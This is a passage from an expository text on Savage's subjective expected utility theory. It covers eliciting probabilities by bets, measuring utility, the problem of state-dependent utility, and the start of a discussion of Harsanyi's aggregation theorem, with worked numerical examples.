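Suppose someone thinks that all sequences of a given number of coin tosses are equally likely. A researcher can find the probability they assign to rain tomorrow by asking them to choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if it rains, and the other pays if the tosses produce any sequence on a given list. The researcher adds one toss at a time and picks the length of the list so that each choice halves the range in which the probability could lie.

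| Tosses | Winning sequences | Preferred bet | The probability of rain is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | coin | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | rain | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | coin | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 5 of 16 | coin | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 9 of 32 | rain | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 19 of 64 | rain | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |

After n tosses the interval is 1/2ⁿ wide. If the person's probability is 0.3, ten tosses would place it between 0.2998 and 0.3008. If they are ever indifferent between the two bets, the researcher has found their exact probability.

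Learning a person's full ranking of options is harder when the prizes are real. Savage imagines a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, choosing between the other two is a different question, because he will be swimming anyway. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three options, then drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank them all honestly.

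### From acts to lotteries

Once every event has a probability, every act has a probability distribution over outcomes. Savage next proves that a person is indifferent between any two acts with the same distribution, as long as each has finitely many outcomes. He does this by turning one act into the other through a series of swaps.

| Act | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | £10 | £5 | £0 | £0 |
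| f after one swap | £5 | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| g | £0 | £10 | £5 | £0 |

The first swap exchanges the payments for HH and HT. By P2, the payments for TH and TT do not affect the comparison, so we can set both to £5. The choice is then between winning £10 on HH and winning £10 on HT, with £5 otherwise. The two events are equally likely, so the person is indifferent. The second swap exchanges the payments for HH and TH and leaves the person indifferent for the same reason. By transitivity, f ~ g.

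In the general proof, the events that need swapping may not be equally probable, so Savage divides them into pieces that are. This is one reason he needs events to be divisible without limit. The same property ensures that for every lottery with finitely many outcomes, some act yields the same outcomes with exactly the same probabilities. A preference among acts is therefore also a preference among all such lotteries.

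### Measuring utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a person ranks lotteries by expected utility if their preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms. *Independence* means that if one lottery is better than another, it is still better when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. *Continuity* means that if one lottery is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is as good as the middle one.

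Savage derives the independence and continuity axioms from his postulates. For independence, he treats a mixture as an act that follows one lottery on some event D and another lottery elsewhere. If two mixtures agree outside D, P2 makes what happens there irrelevant to the choice between them. Savage then shows that the preference between two lotteries is the same whether they apply to the whole set of states or only to D. Continuity follows from P6.

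The continuity axiom also provides a way to measure utility. Suppose the prizes are a concert ticket, a restaurant dinner and nothing, and the weather makes no difference to how much the person would enjoy them. Suppose also that the ticket is assigned a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between the dinner and a bet that wins the ticket on five of eight equally likely sequences of tosses, the dinner has a utility of 5/8. The same method works for prizes outside this range. If the person is indifferent between the ticket and a one-quarter chance of a holiday, with nothing otherwise, the holiday has a utility of 4.

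These measurements predict other choices. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, and consider two acts:

- *Ticket if dry, nothing if it rains.* This gives a 70% chance of the ticket.
- *Dinner if dry, ticket if it rains.* The person would accept a five-in-eight chance of the ticket instead of the dinner on a dry day. After this replacement, the overall chance of the ticket is 0.7 × 0.625 + 0.3 = 73.75%.

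The person should prefer the second act. The two percentages are also the expected utilities of the acts. In *Savage for Dummies and Experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker use this kind of replacement to prove the expected utility formula without von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their main task is to show that the exchange rate is the same everywhere, so that someone who would swap the dinner for a five-in-eight chance of the ticket would also swap it if the dinner were available only on dry days.

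### Acts with infinitely many outcomes

So far the formula covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage conceded that this might seem enough in practice. The length of a human life, for example, takes finitely many values if one rounds it to the nearest second. But he thought that infinite sets often make a theory simpler, and that geometry would be very difficult if it allowed only finitely many points.

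P7 extends the formula to acts with infinitely many possible payments, such as a payment that varies continuously with the amount of rainfall. Divide the range of utilities between the worst and best payments into 100 equal bands. Given that the payment falls within a particular band, P7 implies that the act is worth no less than the bottom of the band and no more than the top. Weighting the bottom and top of each band by the band's probability and adding them up gives a lower and an upper limit for the value of the whole act, and these differ by one-hundredth of the range. The act's expected utility lies between the same limits. As the bands become narrower, the limits converge, so the act's value must equal its expected utility.

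### Bounded utility and countable additivity

Savage chose not to assume that utility was bounded, partly because statisticians often use a penalty proportional to the square of an error, which has no upper limit. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates imply that utility is bounded, which surprised Savage.

To see why, suppose that utility had no upper limit. Let f yield an outcome worth at least 2 on an event with probability 1/2, at least 4 on a second event with probability 1/4, at least 8 on a third with probability 1/8, and so on. Each event adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so f is better than every possible outcome. Let g be the same as f except that it yields something even better on the first event, so that g is better than f. But each act is better than every outcome the other might yield, so P7 implies indifference between them, which is a contradiction.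 A similar argument rules out utility without a lower limit.

Even without P7, no single outcome can be infinitely good or bad. Pascal treated salvation as infinitely good, and people often speak of death as infinitely bad. Savage thought that anyone willing to cross a street to greet a friend does not treat death as infinitely bad.

Probabilities in Savage's theory are finitely additive, but most mathematicians also assume *countable additivity*. This means that for an infinite sequence of events, no two of which can occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. In the counterexample to P7, the person drawing a ticket from all the positive whole numbers gave each number a probability of zero. Countable additivity rules out this belief, because the zeros add up to zero but the person is certain to draw some number. Savage knew of no argument that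 such a belief is unreasonable, so he did not make countable additivity a postulate.

*A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) notes that integrals with respect to a finitely additive measure are defined only for bounded functions, whereas countable additivity also allows some unbounded ones.

One more condition on preferences, which Abdellaoui and Wakker call set continuity, makes the probability countably additive. It concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, with no state common to them all. If f is better than y, then a bet that pays x on one of these events and y otherwise must become worse than f at some point in the sequence. The belief about the numbered tickets violates this condition. No ticket number belongs to all of the events "greater than 10", "greater than 100" and so on, but the person regards each event as certain, so a bet on them never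 loses value.

### Why finitely many states are not enough

P6 fails whenever there are only finitely many states, as in the omelette example, so the theorem does not apply in these cases. Dropping P6 causes two difficulties.

Many probability measures may fit the same preferences. If the cook would rather bet on a good egg than on a rotten one, the chance of a good egg is above one-half, but it could be 51% or 99%. Preferences among the other acts narrow the range, but Gaifman and Liu note that they do not usually reduce it to one number. Some indifferences do. For example, if the cook does not care which state to bet on, each must have a probability of one-half.

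The other difficulty is that there may be no probability measure at all. De Finetti had conjectured that every qualitative probability on a finite set of states agrees with some probability measure. Savage listed this as an open question in 1954, and Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with only five states in 1959. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) presents it as four comparisons, which can be applied to a race between horses a, b, c, d and e. The last column uses invented numbers to illustrate the example.

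| Less likely winner | More likely winner | Chances out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| c | a or b | 6 and 6 |
| b or d | a or c | 7 and 7 |
| a or e | b or c | 11 and 11 |
| a, b or c | d or e | 12 and 12 |

No probabilities can satisfy all four comparisons. Horses a, b and c appear twice on each side, and d and e once, so the probabilities on the left must have the same total as those on the right. But each event on the left is supposed to be less likely than the one beside it, which would make the left total smaller.

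The ranking is nevertheless a qualitative probability. Chances of 1, 5, 6, 2 and 10 out of 24 for horses a to e give an initial ranking of all 32 events. The only ties between events with no horse in common are the four in the table, which the person breaks as shown. The person breaks a tie between events that share horses by ignoring the shared ones. No three events have the same total chance, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle. If the only outcomes are winning and losing a prize, the person's preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates except P6.

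The starting chances almost represent this ranking, since they never contradict it and only give equal probability to some events that it separates. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) reports that the smallest counterexamples have five states, and that every ranking of five states has a probability measure that never contradicts it. Some rankings of six states have no such measure.

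Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition. If two lists of events have the same length, and each state appears the same number of times in both lists, then it cannot be that every event in the first list is no more likely than its partner in the second and at least one is strictly less likely. This must hold for lists of every length. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) shows that no finite set of such conditions is enough for all finite state spaces. In *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), Caradonna and Chambers give an equivalent test. They write each event as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry per state, and allow the same row of whole numbers to be added to both sides of any comparison. A probability measure exists exactly when this never produces a cycle.

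These conditions are much less intuitive than P2. Savage avoids them by using P6, because comparisons with many small events rule out this kind of inconsistency.

### Other ways to obtain a probability

If the set of states is finite, the fine gradations needed for measurement must come from something other than the states. In *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, Gul (1992) derives subjective expected utility from continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom.

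Ramsey's older strategy uses the outcomes as a measuring scale. The researcher first finds an event H such that the person is indifferent between winning x on H and y otherwise, and the reverse, so H must have a probability of one-half. The researcher then looks for outcomes such that the person is indifferent between "a on H, d otherwise" and "b on H, c otherwise". The difference in utility between a and b then equals the difference between c and d. Repeating this produces a scale of outcomes separated by equal steps in utility. If the person is indifferent between an improvement of seven steps when it rains and one of three steps when it is dry, then 7p = 3(1 − p), and the probability of rain is 0.3. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* follows this strategy with a finite set of equally spaced outcomes, and never requires a choice between a gamble and a certain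 outcome.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann took a different approach in 1963, adding lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. In their theory, an act is like a bet on a horse race whose prize is a ticket for a roulette wheel. Each state determines a lottery, and the lottery determines the outcome. People can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries within each state, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to acts from the start.

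HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* gives the proof in two stages. Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence imply that a person values an act by adding up an expected utility for each state, calculated with that state's own utility function. At this stage, the states have no separate probabilities. A further axiom requires the person to rank lotteries in the same order in every non-null state. The utility functions must then be the same apart from their zeros and units, so the function for state s has the form bₛu + aₛ, where u is common to all states. The probability of state s is bₛ divided by the sum of the b values over all states. For example, if the utility difference between winning and losing a prize is 3 when the first horse wins, 2 when the second wins and 1 when the third wins, the probabilities are one-half, one-third and one-sixth.

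This axiom is stronger than P3. The person who valued a taxi ride at 2 in the rain and 1 in dry weather, and fifty pounds at 3 in both, satisfied P3. But in the rain they would prefer the taxi to a 50% chance of the money, and in dry weather they would prefer the chance of the money, so they violate Anscombe and Aumann's axiom.

The Anscombe–Aumann proof is much shorter than Savage's and gives a unique probability measure even with two states. However, the theory takes some probabilities as given, so it does not derive all probability from preference. Abdellaoui and Wakker report that economists now use this framework more often than Savage's to develop theories of ambiguity.

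Abdellaoui and Wakker keep Savage's acts and replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out any infinite sequence of equally likely, non-null events of which no two can occur together. The second, *solvability*, applies when an act f is worse than g but would become better than g if a certain improvement were made throughout some event. It requires that the event have a part on which the same improvement would make f exactly as good as g. Given solvability, a person maximises expected utility over acts with finitely many outcomes if and only if their preferences satisfy P1 to P5 and the first condition. The probability and utility are as unique as in Savage's theorem.

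Their proof divides the states into equally likely events plus a smaller remainder, so it doesn't need exact halves or infinite unions of events. It covers some cases that Savage's theorem excludes, including a fair die with only two outcomes, winning and losing. It does not cover the same die with a third outcome in between, because solvability would then require dividing a single face of the die, which is impossible.

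Gaifman and Liu keep P6 but divide events in a different way that doesn't require infinite unions. They can build a suitable model with countably many states as the limit of a sequence of finite models. They also rely less on constant acts than Savage does. In their example, Savage's constant acts require a traveller to imagine arriving by plane even when the airline has cancelled the flight. For acts with finitely many outcomes, Gaifman and Liu need only two constant acts, one better than the other, and can assign a utility to any outcome that some act yields on a non-null event.

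## State-independent utility, and whether the probabilities are beliefs

Savage's theorem yields a single probability measure on the assumption that utility does not vary with the state, but his postulates do not guarantee this. Someone whose choices satisfy all seven postulates may enjoy everything less in some states than in others. In that case, the probabilities Savage would derive are not the person's beliefs.

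### Why choices do not fix the probability

Let p and u represent a person's preferences, and let q be any other probability measure that gives zero probability to the same states as p. For every other state, define a utility that depends on the state as well as the outcome:

v(s, x) = p(s)u(x) / q(s).

Then q(s)v(s, x) equals p(s)u(x) in each state, so for every act f

Σ q(s)v(s, f(s)) = Σ p(s)u(f(s)).

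Each act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so we cannot distinguish the descriptions by observing choices between acts. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the corresponding argument for infinitely many states.

In the earlier coin-toss example, a researcher concluded that someone gave rain a probability of 0.3. Suppose this person enjoys every prize half as much in the rain as in dry weather. Their real probability of rain is then 6/13, or about 0.46. A prize in the rain counts for 6/13 × 1/2 = 3/13 and the same prize in dry weather counts for 7/13, a ratio of 30 to 70. This person would therefore make the same choices as someone who gives rain a probability of 0.3 and enjoys prizes equally in all weather.

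P3 and P4 do not rule this out. P3 requires the person to rank outcomes in the same order in every non-null state. P4 adds that the utility gaps between outcomes must keep the same proportions. If a dinner is halfway between nothing and a concert ticket in dry weather, it must also be halfway between them in the rain. But neither postulate requires the gap between the ticket and nothing to be the same size in both kinds of weather. Stricter postulates about preferences between acts would not help either, because both descriptions give the same preferences.

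*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) shows that choices reveal little about beliefs. If there are finitely many states, an analyst could attribute the same uniform probabilities to everyone who maximises SEU, however differently they behave, and explain the differences by their utilities. Even a null state may have a positive probability, as when death is null for someone who doesn't care what happens to their wealth afterwards. We can safely conclude only that a non-null state has a probability above zero. Choices reveal much more about utility. In the non-null states, every such description agrees on the order of the outcomes, on which differences between them are larger, and on the person's attitude to risk.

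### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in 1990 in which the probabilities depend on a choice of currency. Tomorrow's exchange rate will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar, and people can change money freely at that rate. Someone is indifferent between winning $100 if the rate is 100, if it is 125 or if it is 150, and values dollar prizes in proportion to their size.

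| | 100 yen | 125 yen | 150 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar value of a $100 prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dollar value of a 15,000-yen prize | 150 | 120 | 100 |
| Probability if dollars count as constant | .3333 | .3333 | .3333 |
| Probability if yen count as constant | .4054 | .3243 | .2703 |

An analyst who offers dollar bets concludes that this person considers the three rates equally likely. Another analyst offers bets with a prize of 15,000 yen, finds that the person values them in the ratio 150 to 120 to 100, and divides each number by the total of 370 to get the last row.

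Both analysts study the same acts and the same preferences. An act that pays $100 whatever happens is constant in dollars, but in yen it pays 10,000, 12,500 or 15,000. A Boston resident who thinks the exchange rates are equally likely and values a dollar the same at each rate would make exactly the same bets as an Osaka resident who has the probabilities in the last row and values a yen the same at each rate. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes the choice of currency in such examples as conventional. An analyst who treated both currencies as constant in a single model would find that the person violates P4, because the dollar bets and the yen bets rank the events differently.

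### Aumann's letter to Savage

The best-known case comes from a letter the mathematician Robert Aumann sent to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) in an appendix to an essay by the economist Jacques Drèze. In Aumann's example, a man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His bets on the result depend both on how likely he thinks she is to survive and on how much money would matter to him without her.

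Savage conceded the point. He replied that he thought the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*). He also defended his own remedy of describing the outcomes more fully.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each, x dollars are worth x to him if she lives.

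| Value of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √x (he becomes cautious) | 1/2 | no consistent ranking of events |
| −x (he renounces wealth) | 1/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| the same for every x (he stops caring) | 1/2 | a probability of 0 |
| x/2 (he enjoys everything less) | 1/2 | a probability of 1/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4. He can bet either that his wife will die or that she will live and a ten-sided die will show 1 or 2. The second bet has a 10% chance of winning. If the prize is $100, the first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. If the prize is $9, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 0.9, so he prefers the first. He seems to change his mind about which event is more likely when the prize changes.

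The husband who renounces wealth violates P3, since he prefers more money overall but less money if his wife dies. Baccelli writes that he satisfies all the other postulates, including P4. But Hartmann later proved that P3 follows from P1, P2, P4 and P7, so the husband must violate P7 too if he satisfies the other three. Receiving $30 whatever happens is worth 30 × 2/3 − 30 × 1/3 = 10 to him, while receiving it only if his wife lives is worth 20. His preference for the second act violates P7, because he likes receiving $30 for certain at least as much as either outcome of that act, $30 or nothing, received for certain.

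The other two reactions are more troubling because they violate none of the postulates, so an analyst would have no warning that anything was wrong. Baccelli gives a similar example in which an expert believes a certain candidate will win an election, but regards this as such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards. Someone who inferred her opinion from her bets would conclude that she thought the candidate had no chance.

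The mistake is harmless if the aim is to predict more bets of the same kind. It matters if the husband is a surgeon and his wife wants his professional opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. Drèze mentions the common view that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which requires separating probabilities from utilities.

Payments for accurate forecasts raise the same difficulty. Under a quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster reports a probability and loses an amount proportional to the square of the error. Economists often say this gets honest reports from people who value money in proportion to its amount. Tsakas shows that it does so only if money is worth the same to them in every state. If a woman thinks her sick husband has an even chance of recovery, but money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, she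 does best to report two-thirds.

### Describing the outcomes more fully

Savage's own example was a woman who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before a picnic, without knowing whether it will be near water or a tennis court. As with the sunglasses and the umbrella, her preference appears to violate P3. Savage replied that the real outcomes are experiences, such as swimming with friends, or sitting on a beach with a racquet while the others swim.

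By the same reasoning, the husband's outcomes are combinations such as "$50 and she has died" rather than sums of money. Baccelli objects that this removes state-dependent utility from the theory by definition, although economists who study insurance find it useful to let the value of money depend on a person's health. Describing outcomes this way also creates impossible acts. To infer a probability from bets, an analyst needs to offer the same prize in different states. If the prize is "$50 and she is alive", one of the bets must deliver it in a state where she has died.

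These are extreme cases of the *constant-act assumption*, which is that for every outcome, some act yields it in every state. Savage used this assumption to derive utilities but did not list it among his postulates. To avoid impossible acts, one could replace each outcome with a sum of money that the person likes equally well, since money can be paid in any state. But Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, reply that a great attraction of Savage's theory is that it can handle outcomes other than money.

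Their own theory for acts with finitely many outcomes needs only P1 to P6 and two constant acts, c₁ and c₀, with c₁ ≻ c₀. Savage's derivation of probabilities already uses no more than these. To find the utility of an act f ranked between c₀ and c₁, they consider bets that yield c₁ if some event occurs and c₀ otherwise.

1. Some of these bets are at least as good as f. Let α be the greatest lower bound of their winning probabilities.
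2. Other bets are no better than f. The least upper bound of their winning probabilities is also α, because a bet with a higher chance of c₁ is always better.
3. Events are divisible in any proportion, so some event has a probability of exactly α.
4. If the bet on this event were better or worse than f, P6 would allow a small change to the event without reversing the preference, which would contradict the first or second step. The bet is therefore exactly as good as f, and f has utility α.

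The same method gives a utility to an outcome that is possible only in some states. Suppose the sixth egg has a 70% chance of being good, and an act yields the six-egg omelette if the egg is good and c₀ if it is rotten. If the cook is indifferent between this act and a 63% chance of c₁, the omelette has a utility of 0.63/0.7 = 0.9. The cook does not have to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg to arrive at this utility.

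This removes most of the impossible acts, but the probabilities still depend on the two that remain. The probabilities are the person's beliefs only if c₁ is better than c₀ by the same amount in every state, and we cannot determine this from preferences between acts.

### Small worlds

Savage admitted that his theory rests on an extreme idealisation, in which a person makes just one decision, how to live, and knows exactly what would follow from it in every state. He called this setting the *grand world*. Anyone who applies the theory uses a *small world* instead, which leaves out many distinctions between states and treats as outcomes things whose value is still uncertain. In an example from *The Foundations of Statistics*, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or no car. Owning the convertible is an outcome in this small world but an act in the grand world, because its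 value to Jones depends on many things he does not know.

Savage found that a small world may satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. For example, suppose an analyst uses tickets to tomorrow's outdoor concert as prizes and distinguishes only between rain and dry weather. The concert is certain to go ahead in dry weather but has only a half chance in the rain, so a ticket is worth half as much in the rain. Someone who thinks the probability of rain is 6/13 will bet as if it were 3/10, like the person who enjoyed everything half as much in the rain.

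Here, the analyst can correct the mistake by adding the concert's cancellation to the description of the states, but cannot tell from the bets that anything is missing. Savage thought small worlds were unlikely to mislead people in this way. He still saw a reason for caution, because he could not find a practical way to tell a reliable small world from a misleading one.

### Treating the probability as a convention

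One response is to keep Savage's probabilities without insisting that they are beliefs. Karni says it is a convention to assume that a constant act has the same utility in every state. No pattern of choices could refute this assumption, so in his view Savage's probabilities do not give Bayesian statistics the behavioural foundation it needs. They are only the numbers that, together with a state-independent utility function, correctly describe the person's choices.

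The convention can lead to errors when someone uses the probabilities beyond the choices they were inferred from. Karni mentions an insurer whose customer can take precautions. The insurer may describe the customer's present preferences correctly but attribute the wrong probabilities and utilities to the customer. When new information arrives, the insurer may then mispredict the customer's new preferences and offer a policy that the customer accepts but that gives the wrong incentives to take care.

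Others give up the separation between probability and utility altogether. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop P4 and allow the value of an outcome to vary with the state. An analyst can then evaluate an act by adding up one number for each state and its outcome, without asking how much of each number is due to probability. These numbers are enough to predict many economic decisions, but the analyst cannot tell from them what the husband believes about his wife's chances.

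### Choices that nobody could face

In the 1980s, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed collecting preferences over imaginary lotteries as well as ordinary bets. The husband compares lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and she has lived" and "$50 and she has died". The analyst states the chance of each combination, so the husband does not need to use his own beliefs about the operation.

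Suppose that in real bets, the husband would exchange $1 if she lives for $2 if she dies. Savage's method would give her a two-thirds chance of living. The analyst then asks him to imagine that she is equally likely to live or die. If he would still exchange $1 for $2, money must be worth half as much to him after her death, and he believes her actual chances are even. If he would now exchange $1 for $1, money is worth the same to him in both cases, and he believes she has a two-thirds chance of living.

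In 1983, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind used comparisons between imaginary lotteries that all give the wife the same chance of survival. These comparisons are not enough to determine the husband's probabilities. The rescaling argument applies to them too, since the analyst cannot tell whether he has really adopted the stated chances. A further theorem by Karni and Schmeidler therefore also uses comparisons between lotteries with different chances of survival. If all these preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms and agree with his ordinary preferences about money given each result, they determine his probabilities.

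The method finds how probable the cautious husband thinks it is that his wife will live, and it does the same for the husband who renounces wealth and the one who enjoys everything less. It doesn't find this probability for the husband who stops caring about money if she dies, but it shows that his indifference comes from his utility and not from certainty that she will live.

The drawback is that no choice could ever reveal some of these preferences. The husband might have to compare "$100 and she has lived" with "$0 and she has died", each as a certainty. He surely has a preference, but no decision of his could bring about either. Anyone who wants to base economics on observed choices will be reluctant to use answers to such hypothetical questions. Baccelli argued in 2015 that a complete solution must nevertheless include something of this kind when the person cannot influence the event.

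### Acts that influence the state

When people can influence the event, their willingness to do so provides more evidence. Economists call this situation *moral hazard*, and it usually makes beliefs harder to measure. An archer who has bet that he will miss the target can miss on purpose, so the bet is a poor guide to what he thinks of his ability.

Drèze began working on the problem in the 1950s and made use of this influence. *Espérance morale avec risque moral* considers a person who chooses an act together with an unobserved strategy that may affect which state occurs. Anscombe and Aumann had assumed that it makes no difference whether a random device picks which of two bets someone will hold before or after the state is known. The archer would want to know which bet he holds before he shoots, and Drèze weakened their assumption to allow for this.

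In a later, simpler version, Drèze assumes that the analyst can observe the action. A sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores faces three possible states: no storm, a storm with minor damage, and a storm that breaks the mast. He can sail alone or take a volunteer crew, who would make a broken mast less likely in a storm.

The analyst looks for two bets such that the advantage of the first over the second is the same with or without the crew. To test this, the analyst offers the sailor two even-chance lotteries. One gives the first bet with a solo voyage or the second bet with a crew. The other gives the first bet with a crew or the second bet with a solo voyage. If the sailor is indifferent between the lotteries, the advantage does not depend on the crew. Since the crew changes only the relative chances of minor damage and a broken mast, the difference in utility between the bets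 must be the same in both states. The analyst can therefore measure the sailor's utilities in both states on one scale.

The crew cannot prevent a storm, so this comparison leaves out the state with no storm. Tomorrow's weather forecast lets the analyst include that state, because the forecast changes the probability of a storm and the sailor can make plans that depend on it. Using both the forecast and the crew, the analyst can compare all three scales and find the probabilities.

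This works only if the available actions and information produce as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none of the lists is a weighted sum of the others. The sailor's enjoyment of money in a given state must also not depend on how he sailed. Drèze admits that these conditions are unlikely to hold in many, or even most, situations.

Karni's own theory also combines actions with information. A patient might receive the result of a cholesterol test, then choose a diet and an insurance policy. Karni assumes that there are bets whose payments exactly compensate for the effect of good or bad health on the patient's utility, and that these bets can be identified from the patient's choices. This replaces Savage's convention with an assumption that has consequences for behaviour. But neither Karni's theory nor Drèze's use of actions helps much with the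 husband in the waiting room, who can't influence the outcome.

### The proxy method

Tsakas uses ordinary bets, but on a different event. In his version of the story, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, and the analyst wants to know how likely the man's wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers, so bets on his recovery are a misleading guide to what she believes.

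Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and receives either the drug or a placebo, each with a 50% chance. The wife knows this but does not know which he received. The analyst asks her to make two bets on whether he received the drug, one that applies only if he recovers and one that applies only if he does not. His health is fixed within each bet, so money has the same value to her whether she wins or loses.

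Let her bets show that she would give an 80% probability to the drug if he recovers, and 40% if he stays paralysed. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r = 0.25. This gives the following probabilities.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

The chance of recovery given the placebo is 5/50 = 10%, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The analyst set out to find this belief, but the trial raised her hopes, so 25% overstates it.

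The method has four conditions. The wife must not care whether her husband received the drug once she knows whether he has recovered. The placebo must leave her original opinion unchanged. She must accept that he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug. She must also believe that the drug makes a difference, since otherwise her two conditional probabilities would be equal and r could be anything. The analyst can check only the last condition from her bets, and only by assuming the first.

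Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. If the placebo effect is a concern, the analyst can instead use, for example, a gene that affects recovery, has no other consequences and is present in half of all men.

Small errors matter if the proxy is only weakly related to the event. If the wife's two answers were 52% and 48%, her original probability of recovery would come out at 48%. Changing the second answer to 49% would lower that result to 32%.

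### Beliefs outside expected utility

Baccelli returned to the subject in 2019. He argued, against common opinion, that the problem is more serious for some theories of choice under uncertainty than for others, and that choices can identify beliefs even when people do not influence the state. Both claims hold if any dependence of utility on the state is the same for every act.

Someone who follows the maxmin rule might think the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. They would then use a 20% chance of rain to evaluate an act that pays more in the rain, and a 60% chance to evaluate one that pays more in dry weather.

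Suppose we describe the same person as enjoying prizes half as much in the rain. To compensate, the weight on rain must double. For the first kind of act, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 0.8, which total 1.2. For the second kind, 0.6 and 0.4 become 1.2 and 0.4, which total 1.6. Probabilities must add up to 1, so we have to divide the scores of the first kind by 1.2 and those of the second by 1.6, which changes how the two kinds compare. If the person had a single belief, every score would have the same divisor and the ranking would stay the same.

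Baccelli proves a general version of this result. A person may use different lists of probabilities for the states when evaluating different acts. If as many of these lists are linearly independent as there are states, and certain technical conditions hold, only one description of the person's utilities and probabilities fits the choices. The probabilities may vary because the person can influence the state, as in Drèze's theory, or because the person is averse to unknown odds, as in this example.

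Baccelli does not think this rescues the attempt to infer a person's beliefs from their choices. The assumption about how utility varies is weaker than Savage's, but choices cannot establish it either. A maxmin decision-maker's set of probabilities may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a belief, so even a unique set may not show what the person thinks is likely. For someone who maximises expected utility, the problem remains unsolved. Under Baccelli's assumptions, the choices of a person who violates P2 may therefore reveal more about the underlying probabilities than the choices of a person who satisfies all of Savage's postulates.

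## Harsanyi's theorem and why it fails when beliefs differ

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society choosing among lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. He assumed that society and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are (*Pareto indifference*). He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

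Savage's theory lets each person have their own probabilities. When these differ, Harsanyi's assumptions usually imply that society must adopt one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose a town with two residents can open a library, a swimming pool, or a community centre with a few bookshelves and a small pool. It can also open nothing. Ann cares only about books, and Bob cares only about swimming.

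| Outcome | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 |
| Swimming pool | 0 | 1 |
| Community centre | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Write U₁(L) and U₂(L) for Ann's and Bob's expected utilities of a lottery L, and U₀(L) for society's. According to Harsanyi's theorem, there are fixed numbers c₁, c₂ and b such that, for every lottery,

U₀(L) = c₁U₁(L) + c₂U₂(L) + b.

The proof begins with Pareto indifference. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for Ann and the same for Bob, both are indifferent between them, so society is too. Society's expected utility therefore depends only on U₁ and U₂.

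Suppose a fair coin decides between two lotteries. For Ann, Bob and society, the expected utility of the combined lottery is halfway between the expected utilities of the original two. A biased coin changes the fraction, but it is still the same for all three. So whenever Ann's and Bob's expected utilities both move a certain fraction of the way from one pair of values to another, society's moves the same fraction of the way. Society's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, plus a constant.

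For example, suppose society gives the library a utility of 2, the pool 1 and nothing 0. These numbers determine its utility for the community centre. An even chance of the library or the pool has an expected utility of 0.5 for each resident, and so does a five-in-six chance of the community centre with nothing otherwise. Both residents are indifferent between the two lotteries, so society must be too. The first lottery has an expected utility of 1.5 for society, so the community centre must have a utility of 1.5 × 6/5 = 1.8. This equals 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6, the weighted sum with a weight of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

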